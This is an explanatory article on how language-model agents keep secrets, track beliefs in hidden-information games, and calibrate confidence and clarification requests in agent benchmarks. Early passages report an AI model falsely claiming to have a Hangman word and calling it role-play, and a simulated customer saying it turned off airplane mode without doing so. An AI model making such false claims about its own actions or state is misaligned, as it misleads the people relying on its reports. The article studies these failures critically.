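Like the narrator of the four rooms, an agent can keep a secret honestly by declining to answer. A false "no" or "I don't know" is a lie if the agent has information that contradicts it and presents it as true to someone who will believe it. The agent must decline whether the player's guess is right or wrong, because declining only when the guess is right would reveal the answer, as a filter that blocks only correct guesses does.

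Players can also keep a secret honestly by being vague. In The Chameleon, the informed players hide the secret word with ambiguous clues, and Karabag and colleagues point out that a misleading clue could get the player who gave it voted out. The chameleon has to pretend to know the word, but everyone has agreed to a game in which one player does this.

That agreement covers pretence within the game, but not false statements about whether the game is being played as agreed. When the testers paused Hangman, GPT-5.1 described its claim to have a word in mind as role-play. This is a poor excuse, because someone who asks for Hangman has agreed to guess a word that exists. The claim was false, but it is harder to settle whether it was a lie, since the model may have had no information that contradicted it.

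A simulated patient can reasonably say that it doesn't know its diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is in the prompt, because a real patient often wouldn't know and the trainee understands that this is an exercise. If the trainee steps outside the exercise and asks whether the program has been given a diagnosis, "no" would be a lie, but the program could keep the secret truthfully by answering, "Yes, but I can't reveal it yet."

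Simulators also make false statements unrelated to protecting a secret. In one of Jain and Sandhu's telecom conversations, the simulated customer told the support agent it was turning off airplane mode but never called the function to do it, and the phone stayed in airplane mode.

A simulator's designers can even build in a false answer. In *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a simulated patient releases items from a medical record when a model playing the doctor asks for them. If the record lacks the information, the simulator may reply that "the patient denies this symptom". But a missing entry shows only that nobody recorded an answer, so the doctor could rule out an illness because of a denial the patient never made. The simulator could reply instead that the record doesn't say, which would be accurate and would reveal no more about the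 diagnosis.

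## What agents say they believe in games where the right belief can be computed

If an agent says an opponent is "57% likely" to be in room A, a tester can judge that estimate only by knowing what probability the agent should have given. In a game, the tester knows the hidden state and has a complete record of what the agent observed. If the tester also knows how likely each observation is in each state, they can compute the best possible belief and compare the agent's answer with it.

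Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, set language models problems of this kind. In one prompt, an opponent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B and belongs to one of two types. The first type plays A 28% of the time, and the second plays A 63% of the time. If the types are equally likely at the start and the opponent plays A, A and B, the probability of the second type is

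(0.63² × 0.37) / (0.63² × 0.37 + 0.28² × 0.72) ≈ 72%.

Even a perfect observer of this opponent would name the right type only 68% of the time after one round and 85% after eight.

### Asking the model and reading its activations

Sobotka and colleagues tested three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played three kinds of game:

- In repeated matrix games, the model and an opponent each choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability that the model has to infer.
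- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest remaining card wins.
- In The Chameleon, one of the four players, the chameleon, doesn't know the secret word.

They obtained two estimates of each hidden fact. For the verbal estimate, they added a question, such as which card another player most likely held, to the game's history. When the question had a fixed list of answers, they recorded the probability the model gave to each one. When the answer was itself a probability, they asked the model to write it down. They told the models to give only the answer, which left no room to write out any reasoning.

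The other estimate came from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. A linear probe is a small separate program that turns these numbers into an estimate:

estimate = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of activations, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Sobotka and colleagues fitted W and b to games for which they supplied the true answer. They took h from one layer at the last word fragment of the prompt, just before the model chose its action. Of 4,000 matrix games, they used 2,600 to fit the probe, 600 to choose its settings and 800 to test it.

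| What the model had to infer | Test games | More accurate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| How often the opponent plays A | 800 | Probe |
| The equilibrium of a matrix game | 800 | Probe |
| Another player's poker card | 400 | Probe |
| The secret word in The Chameleon | 230 | Verbal |
| Who the chameleon is | 230 | Probe |

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing only their own. The models' verbal answers on this task were worse than always answering with the average equilibrium.

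The secret word was an exception because Sobotka and colleagues used a different kind of probe for it. This probe measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word, with no training on true answers. The verbal estimate therefore did worse than every trained probe and better than the only untrained one.

Sobotka and colleagues plot these five results without printing the accuracies, but give approximate figures for identifying an opponent's type. Accuracy with the larger models was above 75% when the types differed in how often they played A. It fell below 65% when each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds. When the prompt gave only each type's payoffs, so that the model had to work out the equilibrium strategies itself, accuracy stayed level or fell further, sometimes almost to the 50% expected from guessing.

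Sobotka and colleagues attribute the decline to the number of reasoning steps, but the amount of evidence also varied. In their sample prompt for coloured rounds, one type plays A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%, so a single red round is very informative and the models' failure looks like a failure of reasoning. In the sample with payoffs only, the two equilibrium strategies call for A about 51% and 70% of the time. Even a perfect observer would identify that opponent only 72% of the time after eight rounds, compared with 85% in the simplest sample, so a tester should expect some drop in accuracy.

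### Do the models know more than they say?

Sobotka and colleagues conclude that models form accurate beliefs but don't report them faithfully. The results support a more limited claim, because the comparison favours the probe in two ways.

The probe learned from thousands of games labeled with the answers, while the model answered without any examples. This difference matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose the opponent has played A in all three rounds so far. Sobotka and colleagues drew opponents evenly from all possible mixtures of A and B, so the best estimate of the chance of another A is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. But they didn't tell the model how they drew the opponents, and they asked it for the "most likely" policy, which after three As is to play A every time. A model that answers 100% answers the question correctly as worded, but it will miss the opponent's actual chance of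 playing A by 20 percentage points on average, compared with about 13 for a probe that has learned to answer 80%.

The probe might also be computing an answer that the model never computed, by combining payoffs and past moves stored in the activations. To check this, Sobotka and colleagues trained another linear predictor on the raw game data for Llama. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating how often the opponent plays A, which is close to a simple count, but no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type.

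This control shows that the model had transformed the game data in a useful way. If the model's payoffs are a and b for playing A (against A and B respectively), and c and d for playing B, the opponent's equilibrium probability of playing A is

(b − d) / (b − d + c − a).

No weighted sum of the four payoffs gives this ratio in every game, so a linear probe can't compute it from them directly. But a large network combines its inputs in many ways, and the probe may have built the ratio from combinations computed for other purposes. A stricter control would train the same probe on a network with random weights, which also combines its inputs but has learned nothing about games.

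A further check measured how many bits it takes to communicate the opponents' types to someone who already has the activations but must learn from examples how to read them. Having the activations cut this number by about 45% for Llama and Qwen3 and by about 17% for gpt-oss. This is evidence that the activations contain the information in a form that is fairly easy to extract, but it doesn't show that the model uses the information or could report it.

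Sobotka and colleagues make the same distinction. They define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can read before the model acts, without assuming that the model relies on it. They argue that the model could use this information, because each later part of the network also starts by taking weighted sums of the activations. However, those parts may use different weights from the probe's.

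The gap between the two estimates therefore doesn't show that the model's verbal reports contradicted the uncertainty it acts on. In the matrix games, the activations generally predicted the model's verbal answer better than they predicted the truth, but a trained probe could also extract a better answer from them than the one the model gave. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model was deliberately hiding that better answer.

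Some of the difference may come from asking the open-weight models for an immediate answer. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could write out their reasoning first. These models' verbal beliefs were much more accurate in almost all the games. They also did better with coloured rounds than without, using the extra evidence that had confused the open-weight models. Sobotka and colleagues couldn't run the probe on these two models because the companies don't give outsiders access to the activations.

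### Updates that shrink during a game

In the example with two types, each B should multiply the odds of the first type by 0.72/0.37, or about 1.95, whether it comes in round 2 or round 20. Sobotka and colleagues compared the change in the model's belief b after each action with the change that the evidence justified:

log[bₜ(1)/bₜ(2)] − log[bₜ₋₁(1)/bₜ₋₁(2)], compared with log[π₁(a)/π₂(a)]

The numbers in brackets are the two types, t is the round, and π₁(a) and π₂(a) are the probabilities that types 1 and 2 would play the observed action a. The correlation between the two changes is 1 if the updates are always proportional to the evidence.

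Early in the game, the beliefs read by the probe followed the evidence much more closely than the verbal ones. Their correlation with the evidence fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of poker and The Chameleon. Llama's early updates were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. The verbal beliefs of GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed the same decline, but more slowly.

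The model may be tracking how often the opponent has played A instead of adding up the evidence for each type. A single action can change that frequency by 50 percentage points in round 2 but by no more than 5 in round 20. The correct belief is also less certain in poker and The Chameleon, because the rules don't determine how likely a player with a given card or role is to take each action. Sobotka and colleagues estimated those probabilities by asking the playing model what it would do in each case.

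Sobotka and colleagues also examined what Llama's activations retained after 15 rounds. The probe learned to read the opponent's first and latest actions most easily and the middle ones least easily. They suggest that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating at the start and end of a game and cheating in between, but they didn't test such an opponent.

### Beliefs that don't guide actions

Once a player in a matrix game has a belief about the opponent, it only has to compute the expected payoff of each action and pick the higher one. Sobotka and colleagues applied this rule to the beliefs they had read from the models' activations in 1,000 games. For all three models, the rule earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play.

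The 95% figure counts every case where the model did worse than the rule, however slightly. The comparison used the probabilities the model gave to both actions, so a model that put 98% on the better action would still do slightly worse than the rule. Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison using only each model's most likely action, so these small losses alone don't explain the result.

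But much of the lost payoff can't come from a failure to use beliefs. When payoffs are random, one action is better for the model in half of all games no matter what the opponent does. In the paper's sample game, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points and A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so the model can choose B without any belief about the opponent. If the rule did better in 95% of games, then in at least 45% of all games the model lost payoff even though it needed no belief.

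The model's preference for the letter A explains part of the loss. When A was the best action, the model often gave it a probability above 90%. When B was best, the model gave it a much lower and more variable probability. The model still preferred A when Sobotka and colleagues changed the order of the actions.

To test whether the models' beliefs affect their actions, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations, aiming to shift what the models believed about how the opponent would play. This moved the model's choice toward what it would do against an opponent who played that way in about 70% of matrix games, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect was at chance for gpt-oss in poker and for all the models in The Chameleon, where the untrained probe supplied a poor direction. Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' actions much more but didn't consistently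 improve their payoffs.

The models also failed to act on the beliefs they stated, so a teammate who hears an accurate estimate from such an agent can't assume that it will play accordingly. Agents can also play well without an accurate belief. In the payoffs-only version, where the opponent's type was hardest to infer, Llama chose the best action against the true type 94% of the time and Qwen3 86%.

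GPT-5.4 mini, a newer model, did much better in the simplest games. Acting on its own stated belief would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, compared with 28.1% of games with three.

### Werewolf players with a list of suspects

A designer can also have separate software track the belief and show it to the agent. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this in Werewolf in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*. Three of the nine players are secretly werewolves, who choose someone to kill each night. By day, everyone discusses who the werewolves are and votes to expel a player. The opposing side has three villagers, a hunter, a seer who can check one player's role each night, and a witch who can save or poison someone.

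The game's code sends each agent only the events its role may see. A separate program turns those events into probabilities for every other player's role. For each event, it changes the log-odds of a role by

w × d × c,

where w is the weight of that kind of evidence, d says which way it points for that role, and c is how credible the observer considers its source. An accusation from a trusted player therefore counts for more than the same accusation from a suspect. Gao and colleagues set these factors by hand and don't claim that the resulting probabilities are calibrated.

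The experiment compared 200 games in which the agents saw the beliefs with 200 in which they didn't, using the same random seeds and the model deepseek-chat. The side opposing the werewolves won 39.0% of games with the beliefs and 20.5% without them. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons. The witch also poisoned fewer innocent players when the agents saw the beliefs.

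However, the agents' actions matched the list's recommendation only about 21% of the time. A player choosing at random among eight others would match it 12.5% of the time, and more often as the number of players fell. In other games, Gao and colleagues showed the beliefs to only one side. The werewolves' opponents benefited more when only the werewolves saw the beliefs than when only the opponents saw them. Werewolves already know who their teammates are, so a list of likely werewolves may have drawn their attention to one another.

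The prompt may also have caused the higher win rate. In the games without beliefs, Gao and colleagues removed the probabilities but kept the instructions that referred to them, and those references to missing information may have made the agents play worse. The researchers report the higher win rate as an association and leave its cause unresolved.

Their records were more useful for diagnosing individual decisions. When an agent votes to eliminate someone other than its strongest suspect, an auditor can look up what the agent had seen and which events led to the suspicion. Such a vote may be a mistake, a sensible response to something the program missed, or a werewolf's deception. Gao and colleagues also tried making agents follow the list more closely, but rejected this because the list often gave several players similar probabilities.

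### Deduction and memory in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give one another a limited number of clues about colours and numbers, and try to play each colour's cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25.

In Hanabi, a player can learn from what a clue leaves out. If someone identifies a player's second card as red but not the first, the first card isn't red. A belief also needs a probability for each remaining possibility, and these probabilities can differ because some cards have more copies than others. Suppose a card may be a 2, 4 or 5 in any of four colours. The deck has two copies of each 2 and 4 but only one of each 5, so if none of these cards is visible elsewhere, the chance of a 5 is 20% rather than one third.

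*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five, with ten games at each team size. It used three kinds of prompt. The basic prompt gives the visible cards and what each clue stated directly. The assisted prompt adds the game engine's list of what each card could still be, strategic advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities step by step. The memory prompt withholds the engine's deductions, and each model has to write its own and carry them to its next turn.

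Supplying deductions helped the reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points over the basic prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9 and o4-mini gained 0.6. All but one of the other models did worse with the deductions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost 4.1 points, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and the GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4 on average.

The deductions may not have caused the gains, because the assisted prompt changed several things at once. Ramesh and colleagues examined this in ten runs of one five-player game played by Grok-3-mini, using a prompt from an earlier benchmark. The model's average score was 15.4 without the engine's deductions and 14.5 with them. It averaged 16.1 with the full assisted prompt, which also told it to calculate probabilities. These differences are small for ten runs of one game, but they suggest that a model may ignore a list of possibilities unless the prompt tells it how to use the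 list.

All four models in that test scored lower when they had to keep track of the game themselves than they did with the assisted prompt. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 3.7 points, Grok-3-mini lost 2.1 and o3 lost 1.2. The memory prompt also removed information about what the other players knew, so the loss reflects the difficulty of both inferring and remembering it. A wrong note can mislead the model on every later turn.

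With the basic or assisted prompts, the best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced human players. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on ratings of Hanabi moves, which raised its score by 7.5 points with the assisted prompt and 6.6 with the memory prompt. The training didn't directly reward accurate notes.

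### Giving the belief to a separate program

The Belief-State Engine, a design by Chattopadhayay and Halder, takes the job of updating beliefs away from the language model. A conventional program does it with exact arithmetic, and the model only chooses actions. The program needs one table of how the hidden state changes after each action and another of how likely each observation is in each state. It then repeats these steps:

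1. It spreads its previous belief over the states that the last action could have led to.
2. It looks up how likely the new observation is in each of those states.
3. It multiplies each state's probability by that likelihood.
4. It divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. If the total is zero, the tables say that the observation was impossible, and the program flags an error.
5. It writes the states and their probabilities into a new prompt, without the history of the game.
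6. The model replies with one action, and the program carries it out.

In the four rooms, "noise, then silence" and "silence, then noise" would produce the same prompt, so the order could no longer affect the model's choice. A human supervisor could also read the belief from the program instead of relying on the model's description of it.

Chattopadhayay and Halder tested the design with GPT-4o on a standard problem called Tiger. A tiger is behind one of two doors. The agent loses 1 point each time it listens, and the sound identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the other. After one sound, opening the door that seems safe has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points, so it is better to listen again. After two sounds from the same side, the belief that the tiger is there rises to 97%, and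 opening the other door has an expected value of about 6.7 points.

| Tiger, 40 games each | Latest sound only | Belief in the model's own words | Probabilities from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the safe door | 32 | 32 | 38 |
| Average number of times listened | 0 | 0 | 1.45 |
| Average score | −12.00 | −12.00 | 3.06 |
| Average Brier score of the belief | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.234 |

Only the agent given the program's probabilities gathered more evidence before opening a door. Its advantage may be due to chance, which would produce a gap of at least six safe doors in about 9% of such comparisons. In a second set of 25 games with the same settings, the agent opened the safe door 84% of the time, not 95%, and averaged −9.23 points.

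The Brier score of 0.500 for the belief in the model's own words is also misleading. An even split between the doors would get the same score, and the testers assigned an even split whenever they couldn't find usable numbers in the text. But the agent opened the safe door 32 times out of 40, which would be very unlikely if it had been choosing at random. Its actions showed that it had used the sound, even if its written belief didn't reflect it.

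The other test was a simulated computer network with six machines, each either vulnerable or secure, for 64 possible states. The agent given the program's probabilities averaged −2.80 points, the one that described its belief in words averaged 7.87, and the one given only the latest observation averaged −5.40. The margins of error overlapped heavily, so none of the three was clearly best. The simulation also left out changes to the machines, so it couldn't test the first step of the update.

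In their abstract, Chattopadhayay and Halder claim improvements over six alternatives in both tests, but they ran only two of the six, and the network results don't support the claim. They acknowledge that their budget limited the experiments.

The design also depends on accurate tables. Suppose the program assumes that the floors in rooms B, C and D creak 20% of the time, but they actually creak 50% of the time. After a noise, it will report a 57% chance that the opponent is in A, but the correct figure is 35%.

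A game's designer can supply such tables for dice, cards and creaking floors, but not for what players say. In nine-player Werewolf, a villager faces 3,360 possible arrangements of the other players' roles, few enough for a program to list. But to update the probability of each arrangement exactly, the program would need figures for how often a werewolf and an innocent player would make each accusation, and the rules don't specify them.

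## Confidence and requests for information in longer agent tasks

When an agent shops online or answers customers, a tester can't compute what the agent should believe, but can compare its stated confidence with whether the task succeeded. The tester can also remove a detail from the request and see whether the agent asks for it.

### From one step to a whole run

Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and the agent can't fix mistakes, the whole run succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An agent that reports 95% confidence at each step is calibrated about its steps, but a user who takes the last report as the chance that the whole run succeeds will be far too optimistic.

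The share of runs that succeed depends on how mistakes in different steps are related. It is 95% if mistakes always occur together, for example because one misreading of the request spoils every step, but only 50% if no run contains more than one mistake. The agent's reports are equally well calibrated in both cases.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show the problem with a coin. Suppose two steps both succeed only if the same coin lands heads. An agent that reports 50% for each is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the reports gives 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If the second step needs tails instead, the run never succeeds. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

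P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The exact calculation for a longer run is the product of each step's chance of success, given that all the earlier steps succeeded. It still assumes that one failed step ruins the run. If the steps were independent and the agent in the ten-step example noticed and repaired half its mistakes, about 78% of its runs would succeed.

Overconfidence at each step can matter more than dependence between steps. Lin and colleagues gave a model chains of four unrelated maths or trivia questions and multiplied its stated confidences to get a confidence for the whole chain. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 16 to 20 percentage points for single questions and 36 to 53 points for whole chains. In the one condition where mistakes tended to occur together, overconfidence shifted the estimate by 47 points and dependence by only 5. Dependence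 was stronger in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where agents had up to 50 steps and later actions built on earlier ones. Even multiplying the steps' true success rates underestimated the success rate for the whole run.

### Which scores predict failure

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, define the uncertainty of a whole run as a sum:

U(run) = U(E₀, O₀) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | Eᵢ₋₁, Oᵢ₋₁) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, Eᵢ)]

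E₀ is the task and O₀ is the user's first request. At turn i, Aᵢ is the agent's action, Oᵢ is the reply from the user or a tool, and Eᵢ is the state of the environment, including the conversation so far. U is usually entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is. The sum separates uncertainty about what the agent will do from uncertainty about what it will learn. Oh and colleagues want successful runs to have a lower total, on average, than failed ones.

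The formula doesn't guarantee this. An agent that searches four rooms in a random order has 4.6 bits of entropy in its actions even if it always finds the opponent, while an agent that makes the same fatal mistake every time has zero entropy. When entropy is the measure, the total also can't fall during a run, even though a user's answer should make the agent less uncertain about the task. Oh and colleagues list modelling such changes as an open challenge.

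They tested simple scores on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. These included the agent's stated confidence and the probability that the agent's model gave to its own words, each averaged over the run. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested other scores on questions that an agent answered after searching for evidence. One measured how much the answers disagreed across ten extra runs, and another came from a small program trained to predict errors from the model's internal activity.

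The table shows how well each score separated successes from failures. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success ranked above every failure. The first four rows come from Oh and colleagues and the last three from Shi and colleagues.

| Task and model | Stated confidence | Word probabilities | Disagreement across runs | Trained on internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
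| Retail service, GPT-4.1 | 0.575 | 0.597 | – | – |
| Telecom service, GPT-4.1 | 0.685 | 0.624 | – | – |
| Retail service, Kimi-K2.5 | 0.523 | 0.469 | – | – |
| Telecom service, Kimi-K2.5 | 0.580 | 0.645 | – | – |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B | – | 0.704 | 0.753 | 0.808 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | – | 0.791 | 0.830 | 0.903 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen3-8B | – | 0.653 | 0.692 | 0.719 |

In customer service, only the scores for GPT-4.1's telecom runs correlated with success more than chance would explain. Kimi-K2.5 completed 96.5% of its telecom tasks, which left few failures to detect. The higher values in the last three rows come from short searches for one answer, so they don't show that those methods would work better in long customer service conversations.

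The trained program did best on every question set, but it had learned from 512 questions labelled with whether the agent's answer was wrong. It also needs access to the model's internal activity. Measuring disagreement doesn't require this access, but running each task ten more times takes much more computation, and is impossible if an action can't be undone.

### Forecasts during a run

An agent can also forecast its own success while it works. Lin and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5-32B agent on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles. At each of up to six steps, the agent stated its confidence in the current action and, separately, the probability that its final answer would be right.

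The agent answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. Its forecasts differed from the actual success rate by 12.5 percentage points on average. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.251, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have received for forecasting 50% every time.

Forecasts went from 17 points too low at the first step to 32 points too high at the sixth, a change the average doesn't show. Runs that ended after three steps succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 13% for those that reached the six-step limit, so a run that is still going is more likely to fail. The lack of a result is therefore evidence, like a silence in the four rooms, but the agent didn't lower its forecasts enough to reflect it.

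A formula that used only the step number had an average error of 4.6 points. However, it was slightly worse than the agent at ranking successful runs above failed ones (0.562 versus 0.591), though the difference may be due to chance. Adjusting the agent's forecasts to match past results cut their average error to 2.8 points but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged, so a developer who checked only the average error would miss it.

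Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (71.7%), but its forecasts were too high at every step, with an average error of 24.8 points. They still ranked successes above failures better than the step number did. In ALFWorld, the step number helped to rank runs, but the agents' forecasts didn't.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, also found overconfidence when comparing the confidence that GPT-5.1 stated at the last step of each run with whether the task succeeded. Across five benchmarks and three prompts, the average gap ranged from 24 to 66 points, always because the agent was too confident. With the simplest prompt, the agent's final stated confidence separated successes from failures well in a simulated shop (0.861) and in ALFWorld (0.849), but did worse than guessing on copies of real websites (0.424).

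Part of the gap between confidence and success may arise because Matsnev defines the agent's confidence as confidence in its chosen action but scores it against the success of the whole task. An agent could be right to be 95% confident in every action and still complete only 60% of its tasks.

Matsnev also found that a score combining the confidences from all the steps can reflect the length of a run instead of the agent's confidence. In ALFWorld, the combined score separated successes from failures at 0.909, but replacing the confidences with random numbers gave 0.916, and using only the number of steps gave 0.957. The score worked because failed runs were longer. His formula takes a geometric mean, which would hardly reflect length if the numbers were random, so these figures probably come from a plain product.

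### Words such as "probably"

Agents usually express doubt to people in words. *MetaFaith* compares such wording with the model's confidence. A tester can do the same for an agent by copying a run at one point, asking the same question in each copy, and measuring confidence by how much the answers vary. Hedging too much is a failure, as is overclaiming. For example, an agent that writes that the key is "probably in the cellar" but names the cellar in every copy is hedging more than its answers suggest it should.

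The spread across runs is worth reporting because it helps predict errors. Shi and colleagues found that disagreement across runs predicted wrong answers better than the probabilities of the model's words did. But it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

The test is also harder to apply to actions than to answers. "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing, so a tester should count them as one answer. But Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences in the task. Two routes to the cellar may be equivalent in one game but not in another where a guard watches the stairs.

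The forecasts in these agent experiments were numbers, so the results don't show whether the same agents would choose "probably" and "certainly" faithfully.

### Missing information and bad reasoning

A user can't tell from low confidence alone what would help an agent. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that try to diagnose whether their confusion comes from a gap in knowledge, a limit on their capability or an ambiguous request. An agent can often fill a knowledge gap by searching and resolve an ambiguous request by asking the user, but neither will help if it has all the facts and still reasons badly.

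In the four rooms, an agent that reports "25% in A" may be right to do so because its sound is switched off, or it may have heard the noise and failed to use that evidence. A tester can tell these cases apart by supplying the information and running the task again, since only the agent that lacked it should improve.

### Separating the request from the action

Matsnev tested whether agents would ask for missing information if they rated the request separately from the action. He altered two benchmarks so that about half the tasks lacked a detail. In WebShop, where an agent buys a product that matches a description, he removed words such as "black" and "leather" but left the product type and price. In ALFWorld, he removed the object or its destination, so a request might become "put a mug somewhere". He labeled each task by whether he had removed something.

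The agent could ask for clarification at any step. If the request was incomplete, the benchmark then revealed the original version and the task continued. Matsnev compared three prompts on five models:

- The first asked for one confidence figure and an explanation after each action, but didn't show the agent its earlier figures.
- The second asked for the same things and kept them in the agent's history.
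- The third also made the agent rate the request from 0 to 1 before choosing an action. A rating of 0 meant exactly one correct solution, 0.5 meant that the user probably had an unstated preference, and 1 meant that critical details were missing. At 0.5 or above, the agent had to ask.

The table averages the results over the five models. F1 combines the share of questions that concerned incomplete requests with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. Accuracy is the share of all tasks in which the agent was right to ask or right not to ask. The last column shows the scores an agent would get by always asking, if exactly half the requests were incomplete.

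| Measure | One confidence figure | One figure, kept in history | Request rated separately | Always asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, WebShop | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| F1, ALFWorld | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, WebShop | 32% | 29% | 49% | 50% |
| Accuracy, ALFWorld | 58% | 63% | 68% | 50% |

The separate rating helped, but in WebShop the agents still did no better overall than one that ignored the request. Only GLM-4.7 did well there, with an F1 of 0.76 and an accuracy of 72%. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.1 was cautious about asking. Its results imply that it asked for more information on 15 of the 31 incomplete requests and 1 of the 39 complete ones.

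The accuracy of about 30% in WebShop is strange, because random guessing would give 50%. With one confidence figure kept in its history, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked about 9 of the 50 incomplete requests and 43 of the 50 complete ones, so missing details made it less likely to ask when they should have made it more likely. A detailed request may be harder to match to a product, which could prompt a question. A complete request might also leave something open, such as a size, even though Matsnev removed nothing from it. An error in the labels would produce the same pattern.

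It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the two kinds of uncertainty. The third prompt told the agent to be meticulous, to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option, and to ask whenever its rating reached the threshold. The other prompts only told it to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. A fairer comparison would add the same instructions to a prompt with a single confidence figure.

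Most of the failures in WebShop happened even though the agent had every detail the user could give. With the third prompt, DeepSeek asked for missing details in 35 of the 50 incomplete requests, so it had the full request in at least 85 of the 100 tasks. It completed only 8 tasks, so at least 77 of those with a full request failed.

### What a question costs

Asking for clarification had almost no downside in Matsnev's experiment. One request revealed the entire original goal, and the simulated user never got impatient, misunderstood or gave a partial answer. A real user has to stop, read the question and reply, and may not know the answer. With the third prompt, DeepSeek sought clarification in 64 WebShop tasks, but the user's request was already complete in 29 of them, so it would have interrupted a real user unnecessarily in nearly half of those tasks.

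Longer prompts may also reduce task success. Across all five models and five benchmarks, success fell from 28.6% with the first prompt to 27.8% with the second and 27.0% with the third. Matsnev argues that rating uncertainty takes reasoning away from the task, but differences this small could be due to chance. The effect varied widely. GPT-5.1's success on copies of real websites fell from 32.1% with the first prompt to 19.2% with the third, while its success on the standard ALFWorld tasks rose slightly.

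Lin and colleagues give a rule for deciding when an interruption is worthwhile. For a history h, the advantage of asking is

E[U | ask, h] − E[U | continue, h],

where U here stands for how well the task turns out, not for uncertainty. The agent should ask if this advantage is greater than the cost to the user.

In the four rooms, suppose the agent has heard a noise, its teammate knows where the opponent is, and the right door is worth 10 points. Opening A without asking earns 5.7 points on average, so the teammate's answer is worth 4.3 points. Now suppose the agent must choose a door and loses 100 points if it chooses wrong. Opening A without asking then loses 37 points on average, so the answer is worth 47 points. The agent is 57% confident in both games, but it should be willing to give up many more points to ask in the second.

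A fixed confidence threshold doesn't account for how easily a mistake can be reversed. Lin and colleagues give the example that opening the wrong file is easier to undo than sending an email to the wrong person. Questions are most useful before an irreversible action, but the best question isn't always about what the agent is least sure of. If a shop sells a jacket in one colour and five sizes, the agent should ask about the size, even if it has no idea which colour the user prefers.

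### What a summary leaves out

In a long task, an agent often continues from a summary of its earlier steps. Suppose it hears the noise and notes "the opponent is in A". After two silent turns, the probability of A should fall to about 8%, but if the agent has only the note, it has no reason to doubt that the opponent is there. "57% in A" would be a better note, but it still leaves out the probability of each of the other rooms.

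LProp, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, passes on the alternatives in numerical form:

1. The first stage reads its evidence and lists possible answers. For open questions, it samples four answers, merges duplicates and adds an "other" category.
2. It gives each answer a probability and stores up to 64 numbers taken from the model's internal activity for that answer.
3. The next stage receives the question, these numbers and new evidence, but not the text that the first stage read.
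4. A small trained network revises the probabilities, and often the stored numbers as well.
5. The system gives the most probable answer and reports one minus its probability as the uncertainty.

The new weight w of answer i is proportional to

[(1 − α)b(i) + αp(i)] × exp(ρᵢ),

where b is the inherited probability, p is the probability based on the new evidence, α sets the balance between them, and ρᵢ here is a learned adjustment for that answer. When α is zero, this has the same form as the belief update in the four rooms, except that LProp learns the factor for the new evidence from examples instead of looking it up in a table.

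In one statistics question, the first stage gave 92% to a wrong answer, D, and 5% to the right one, B. B rose to 77% after the system read a new derivation, and to 87% after a check of that derivation. A summary that included only D as the answer would have left out B. Shi and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

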